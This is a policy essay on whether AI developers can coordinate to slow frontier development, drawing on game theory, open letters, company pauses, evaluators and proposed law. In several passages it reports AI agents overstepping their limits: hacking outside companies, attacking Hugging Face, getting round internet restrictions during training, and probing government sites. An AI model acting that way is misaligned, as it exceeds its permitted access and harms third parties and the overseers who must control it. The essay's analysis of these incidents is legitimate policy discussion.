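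Competition also changes what a correction could achieve. A donor who gives $16 more loses $16, whatever other donors do. A developer that paces alone loses customers to its rivals, so a small increase in goodwill would not persuade it. But small effects on donations may understate what a change in expectations could do in a stag hunt. In the worked example with r at 0.2, a developer switches from racing to pacing when its confidence that its rival will pace rises from 45% to 55%, while the same change of mind might lead a donor to give a few dollars more.

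Developers also have a better case than the Australian politician for saying that their restraint is futile. Emissions add up, so if a country emits a million tonnes less, others would have to emit a million tonnes more to cancel the benefit completely. But a developer that stops doesn't prevent advanced AI if even one competitor builds it, although stopping may delay it.

Fatalism is less justified about AI than about climate, because less of the outcome is already fixed. Carbon dioxide from the last century's coal is already in the air, so climate fatalists are right that some warming is unavoidable. But nobody has yet built the kind of AI that developers call inevitable. The chips and published methods exist and would be hard to withdraw, but people still have to decide to use them for the next training run.

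The number of people involved matters too. Climate policy can achieve a good deal if 69% of people contribute, but a pause in AI might fail because of one refusal. Suppose a pause would work only if all five developers joined, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining. A developer that puts this chance at 60% for each of the others will think there is a 13% chance that all four join. Learning the true figure would raise its estimate to 41%, still below the 50% it would need in the example with r at 0.2. The developers' decisions wouldn't really be independent, however, because five companies can negotiate with each other in a way that millions of households can't.

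## Open letters and joint statements as public signals

Before AI companies can negotiate a pause, each needs some reason to think the others might agree to one. A joint letter could supply that reason by making the signatories' support common knowledge, although a signature shows only that the signer accepts the text.

When the American government was pressing AI companies to relax their limits on military use, some Google and OpenAI employees used an open letter to signal where they stood. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their claim that officials wanted to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The employees wrote that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Four better-known statements since 2023, about the danger or pace of AI, gave rivals much less information about each other.

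### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. It quoted OpenAI's remark that the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and said that point had come. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue.

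Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued and that today's systems are far more powerful than GPT-4.

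Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter. He broke no promise, because the letter asked for a pause that included everyone, and no such pause began. Rivals therefore could not infer from his signature what he would do without such a pause.

A failed appeal can also make a pause seem less likely. The letter described an "out-of-control race", and everyone could then see that no leading developer had responded. A developer that had privately hoped for a pause might reasonably have become more pessimistic, though nobody measured whether any did.

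Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed. Meta's leaders did not, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly disagreed. The statement might have kept OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from underestimating each other's concern about the risk. But someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%, and it didn't commit anyone to any action.

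Eight days after the statement appeared, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have helped, but Britain's prime minister had already discussed existential risks with the same three executives six days before it came out.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. That statement has 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Geoffrey Hinton signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, and no major government had adopted such a ban by the end of November 2026. A developer can learn almost nothing about its rivals from the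 public's signatures, though politicians may learn something about voters.

### More than a thousand employees

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several competing AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is a much better test. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

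SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A copy of that day's list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the smaller Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to Mowshowitz, the only conspicuous absence was SpaceX, which owns xAI. None of the companies with the most signatories is Chinese, so the letter was mainly a signal between American rivals.

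Nobody asked the signatories beforehand how many colleagues they expected to join them, so we can't tell whether the letter corrected a perception gap. It surprised some observers. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the letter. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, called such agreement between bitter rivals "striking". But all three already wanted more caution about AI, and none worked at the companies concerned.

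An employee could also have found the numbers discouraging. By one count from that evening, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough, because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind. The totals also include salespeople and recruiters, and a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. We don't know how many of the employees who didn't sign disagreed and how many never considered signing.

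The signatures added after the names became public offer a rough test of whether many employees had agreed with the letter but kept quiet because they felt alone. If so, seeing a thousand colleagues' names should have prompted a rush of new signatures. Willison (2026) found 1,324 signatories on 2 August, an increase of 17% in five days. At OpenAI the number rose from 330 on the first day to 394 by October. These modest increases suggest that few people had held back for this reason. But the organisers had probably approached the most willing people first, and someone whose view of his colleagues changed in August might have seen little point in adding another name to such a long list.

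### What a signature is worth

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately chose vague wording and were right to, because many people would not have signed a letter that mentioned stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants an international halt, called the result "softpedaling". Both have a point, since vague wording attracts more signatures but makes each one less informative.

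Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 40% confident that its rival will pace. In the worked example with r at 0.2, pacing is worthwhile only if that confidence reaches 50%. The rival's leaders have an 80% chance of signing a vague letter if they are willing to pace and a 60% chance if they aren't. Seeing them sign raises the developer's confidence only to 47%, so it still races.

Now suppose each signatory instead promises to slow down if named rivals verifiably do the same. Perhaps 40% of willing leaders would sign, but only 5% of unwilling ones. A signature would then raise the developer's confidence to 84%. This letter would attract fewer names than the first but could change the outcome. The 5% estimate may be too low, because Aumann's objection to non-binding promises applies here too.

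News coverage made the signal even less precise. ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described a request the letter had avoided making, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* did much the same. A rival who read only the headlines would have overestimated how many of these employees wanted to slow down.

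The letter also repeated part of the inevitability belief. More than a thousand insiders said publicly that competition kept every company from slowing down alone, and Gao added that no individual actor was willing to. The signatories made this point to argue that governments could help everyone slow down together, but readers could still conclude that the race was unstoppable. No experiment has tested which message readers took away.

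### How much it costs to sign

Axios reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. That made signing less risky for OpenAI's staff, since they were unlikely to anger an employer that had worked on the text. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore better evidence of its public position than the 330 signatures are of internal dissent. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some people evidently thought signing was risky.

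A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted "Pacing the Frontier" with the letter that OpenAI employees wrote in November 2023 to get the board to reinstate Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed that letter and threatened to leave for Microsoft if the board refused. Their departure would have wrecked the company, and the board could easily calculate the damage. Altman returned within days. Nobody who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to do anything if the government ignored it.

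In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny wrongdoing and say that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. The disputed conduct concerned their contacts with outsiders and access to an executive's email, so the dismissals weren't a punishment for signing. But Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular, and other employees might have suspected a connection.

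The next expression of concern by staff was anonymous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of whom may not have worked for the companies.

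The employees wrote no letter, so they made no joint request, and nobody can count those who agreed or declined. An Anthropic researcher who read the article learned that some people at OpenAI shared his fears, but not who or how many. The July letter, by contrast, gave the number of signers and most of their names, but didn't show how strongly each person held their view.

### Before and after

The case that these letters changed something rests mainly on the months after July 2026, when company leaders began to talk about pacing. The order of events that year makes it hard to say how much of this the letter caused:

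| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| 13 July | Economists, AI researchers and executives warn about AI's economic effects |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked outside companies |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes a plan for pacing |
| 24 November | Axios reports the fears of staff |
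| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model |

The strongest evidence that the letters had an effect is that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, links to the July letter when he states the goal of his plan. But the reasons he gives for changing his mind are AI's growing ability to build its successors and the hacking by OpenAI's agents. He had also signed the letter, so citing it showed that he still agreed with it, not that it had persuaded him. He cites the 2023 letter too, but only to say that pausing "made little sense" then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

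Influence also ran in the other direction. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The employees wrote almost exactly the same thing in July. Their letter may have turned one company's argument into a shared position.

The letter may have made it easier for AI executives to propose a slowdown. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman agreed with Amodei's plan within hours. Before July, an executive who proposed a slowdown might have expected rivals to mock or exploit it. By September, he knew that his company's main rival had endorsed the idea and that the rival's chief scientist had signed the letter. This is how a public signal should work, but neither Altman nor Amodei has said that the letter made the difference.

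SpaceX's AI company had no signatories on the July letter, yet Musk also backed the direction of Amodei's plan in September. This suggests that something other than the letter, perhaps the hacking, moved companies with and without signatories. The evidence is weak, because Musk had called for a pause in 2023 and may not have needed persuading.

In November, Amodei announced the delay six days after Mills published her article. The article can't have caused the decision to delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned delays in training a recent model when Mills asked for comment. It may have affected when Amodei talked about the delay.

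The July letter asked the American government to act, and four months later it had achieved little of that. Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement at the end of November. Politicians were paying attention, though. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted Americans to "hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says that a law had become more likely, but attributes this to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern. If Congress passes one, the letter's supporters will have to show that the letter contributed to it alongside those pressures.

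## Company pledges and pauses since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of three rival developers endorsed it within hours. Over the next twelve weeks the leading companies made promises, held back a model and delayed a training run. Some of these acts required large sacrifices, whereas signing the July letter had required almost none, so rivals could learn more from them.

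### The essay and the first replies

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and set no limit on its own speed. Training would continue, and pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe.

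Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman committed his company to anything. The New Indian Express' opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argued that endorsements that don't specify a rate of progress "cost nothing".

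The same column claims that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI company each called President Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, because it would entrench the three leading developers. If so, Musk's company helped block one form of coordination a month before he praised another. Nvidia's position is easier to understand, since Jensen Huang's company sells chips to nearly everyone in the race. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. He was defending the view that each company can judge for itself when to wait.

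Trump's refusal mattered more, because the second step needs his government's permission and the third needs its diplomacy. Within three days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

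Amodei's proposal gave the Global Times something to criticize. He wanted the United States to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China, which would protect the American lead. The New Indian Express compares this with the "subversion" world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that model the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but Amodei wrote far more about chips than about sharing safety information with Beijing. His approach has the advantage of not requiring China's trust. But a Chinese official who reads about pacing and export controls in the same essay can easily conclude that pacing is a tactic.

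### OpenAI stops and its rivals carry on

Before the essay, OpenAI had paused its reinforcement learning and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got round its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about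 the model's safety, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI gave up far more with these pauses than it would have with an endorsement. However, it was reacting to its own accidents and planned to resume when its own safeguards improved. A company determined to win the race would also stop if it kept losing control of its models. A rival could therefore conclude that OpenAI was willing to stop in an emergency, but not that it would slow down in return for others' restraint.

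One leader's pause didn't lead the other companies to hold back their products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. OpenAI itself had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November. But companies had probably trained much of what they released in October before the September pause, so the releases are weak evidence of whether anybody slowed the development of later models.

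On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Meta and Nvidia signed it too. Because both advocates and opponents of pacing can sign the accord, a company's signature gives rivals little help in telling which side it is on.

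By 18 November the developers still knew little about each other. When a reporter asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He thought a race "in the fog of war" was a bad thing, according to TheWrap. Both companies had promised more than two months earlier to admit evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI had announced that researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, would evaluate its models' safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy between firms can make mutual pacing break down even when both would prefer to keep to it.

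On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers share capability thresholds. In an example from Holland & Knight, a developer whose model can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before going further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears. Rival companies can both see whether a model has passed an agreed test, even when they sincerely disagree about whether one of them has slowed down.

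### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. Anthropic was also holding back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Altman and Brockman then published their own post about limits.

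Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Only pretraining is delayed, but even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and kept to that speed for the other 46, it would make about 77% more progress in a year than at its old pace.

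Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it limits how quickly each model can help build the next. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations of models a year, while 60 to 90 days would allow between four and six. No developer trains close to 26 major models a year, and the previous model can continue the research in the meantime, so Anthropic's rule has little effect on it today. The rule would begin to matter if AI shortened the time between models from months to weeks.

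Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier. According to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay therefore began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, so it gave up less by delaying the release than it would have by delaying training.

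### What a rival could learn

All these acts were public. They differed in how much they cost and in how much an outsider could check:

| Act | Cost to the company | What would end or change it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Hassabis endorse the essay | None | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Some secrecy | The companies' own decisions | Whatever the evaluators publish |
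| OpenAI postpones its stock listing to 2027 | Later access to investors' money | OpenAI's judgement | That it hasn't listed, but not why |
| OpenAI pauses training | Lost progress | Better safeguards at OpenAI | Very little |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | OpenAI's safety judgement | That customers can't buy it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's safety progress | A statement in its share prospectus |
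| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Little at today's pace | Anthropic's own decision | Evaluators could check it |

A delay is evidence of willingness to pace only if a company that meant to race would refuse it. Anthropic's delay is ambiguous, because a company racing against China might also spend weeks protecting its weights to stop China from stealing its models. Weeks spent on alignment are better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't said how it divides the time between the two.

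Altman cited safety when OpenAI postponed its listing, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But OpenAI was making heavy losses at the time, so it may have had other reasons to wait before publishing its accounts.

None of the actions in the table depends on what a rival does. That makes them easy to start, because no company has to wait for another to act first. It also means that a rival can't prolong Anthropic's delay by joining it, or expect to end it by racing.

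### Can anyone check?

The Tech Trenches blogger makes the verification objection most fully. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger also thinks the 14-day rule depends on the company's own distinction between research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer.

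Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is the one independent piece of evidence for the delay. In it, the company had already said that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus can't show whether the run would otherwise have started in November, since large technical projects run late for many reasons.

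The prospectus also gives some reason to doubt that Amodei was trying to please investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, and he published his essay eleven days later. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had complained in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. But Anthropic first disclosed the training delay before it sold the shares, in a list of things that might hurt the business, where a company hoping to use the delay to raise its share price would be unlikely to put it.

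Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay and closed up 15.9%. This doesn't show that investors rewarded restraint, or that they didn't believe in it, because the delay had been public for five weeks and index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close for an unrelated reason, as Tech Trenches notes.

Developers rely mainly on embedded evaluators to make their pledges checkable. Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei as saying that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can see the training schedule could confirm in January when the run begins, and one who can read last summer's plans and chip reservations could also judge whether the November date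 was real.

The New Indian Express doubts that anyone can measure pace. The nuclear test ban of 1963 covered the atmosphere, space and the sea but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect. Later arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good objection to an agreement with China that relied on observation from a distance, but a weaker one to using evaluators inside a company, since METR did estimate Anthropic's pace from internal data. That estimate also embarrassed Anthropic, which was urging everyone to slow down, and this suggests that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings.

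The evaluators still depend on Anthropic's goodwill. Bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to remove material from what they publish. Karpf adds that bank supervisors have influence only because the state can punish a bank. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. OpenAI has also invited METR, which partly answers his objection, because OpenAI has no reason to choose an evaluator that favours its main competitor.

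Evaluators mainly change what the companies expect of each other. If the same organisation reports publicly on both companies, each knows what the other has read, like the players in the email game once a trusted mediator informs both. But an accurate report can make a race more likely, because a developer that had hoped for restraint will give up that hope if the evaluators find that a rival is speeding up.

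### Promises with conditions

A conditional commitment could also change payoffs. In the worked example with r at 0.1, racing is dominant and both developers get 7. If one developer binds itself to copy whatever the other does, the other can no longer race alone for 12. It gets 10 if both pace and 7 if both race, so it paces.

The promise has to be binding, since at r = 0.1 the developer that made it would gain by breaking it once its rival had slowed down. The developer also has to be able to see what the rival is doing. If payoffs build up evenly over a year and the rival secretly races for a share d of the year before being caught, after which both race, the rival gets 12d + 7(1 − d). This is more than 10 only if the rival stays hidden for over 60% of the year. If r is 0.05, just over 11% is enough. Cheating therefore has to be caught sooner when developers think AI is less dangerous.

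Choosing which companies a pledge should depend on is also difficult. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Requiring everyone to take part lets any one company block the slowdown. A condition that names only OpenAI and Google would be easier to meet, but it would leave Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a small group could probably slow down without the others for a few months, but not for years.

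### Permission and compulsion

American companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. Some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose, including deals between competitors simply to produce less. Courts judge others by weighing their benefits against their harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put an agreement to slow down in the first group, where a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. An agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company set its own timetable would look much safer legally, but it wouldn't commit the companies to slowing down.

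Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks without a government taking part. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so companies that also operate there could still face its antitrust rules even with American permission. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

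Sacks points out that the two leaders need no permission to slow down separately, as Anthropic's delay shows. Permission would matter for a developer that is willing to slow down only if others do. It would remove a legal penalty for agreeing and let companies tell each other what they intend, but it wouldn't give them any reason to keep their word. That may be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do.

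Legislation can give developers a reason to pace. With r at 0.1, a penalty for racing worth more than 2 makes pacing the better reply to a rival who paces, and a penalty above 3 makes pacing better whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 3, the law turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which the developers still have to trust each other. A penalty in that range would therefore have to be combined with evaluators and public promises, while one above 3 could work even among companies that expect each other to race.

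Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing and evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI can improve AI, and block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. States could go further, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm. He prefers regulation to voluntary promises because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But an American law wouldn't change the payoffs for a company in China.

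Critics say Amodei's evaluator plan would create a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a classic way to raise rivals' costs, because a rule Anthropic has imposed on itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, a year of evaluation costs Anthropic roughly what it earns in a day, but the same bill would put a small competitor out of business.

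The pattern that Il Foglio describes doesn't establish the motive, though. A sincere developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also accept a rule first and ask the state to extend it, because that is how it gets from 7 to 10. The details of the rule would be better evidence, since a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leaders most, while expensive paperwork for every developer would burden newcomers most. Anthropic is also unlikely to be favoured by the government it is asking for regulation, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March.

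### A belief about speed

Amodei still believes that somebody will build advanced AI. He still calls stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In January 2026 he also thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but in September he asked the industry for one.

In the second essay, Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed, but depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Amodei accepts that people can choose how and how fast to build AI, but sees hardly any choice about whether to build it.

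He also believes that restraint can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is the inevitability loop in reverse, with rivals copying caution because they expect to lose staff without it. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to set an example. He also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice mainly to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters.

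It is hard to say whether a change in beliefs about rivals caused any of these pledges and pauses, because much else happened around the same time. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. AI was also speeding up AI research, and by November politicians were threatening new laws and California was suing OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

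In the worked example, such incidents raise r. If r rises from 0.12 to 0.2, two developers who would have raced whatever they expected of each other will now pace if each is at least 50% confident that the other will too. They might therefore start to pace without either having become more trusting. We would expect the pledges of autumn 2026 whether the danger had changed the game or public promises had changed the players' expectations.

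Anthropic's decision in January could provide a little evidence about whether developers slow down because of their own readiness or because of what they expect from rivals. If Anthropic has finished its safety work and starts training on time, the delay was about its own readiness. If it is ready but waits longer because OpenAI or Google has verifiably slowed down too, it will be the first time a developer has slowed down because of what it expected from a rival.
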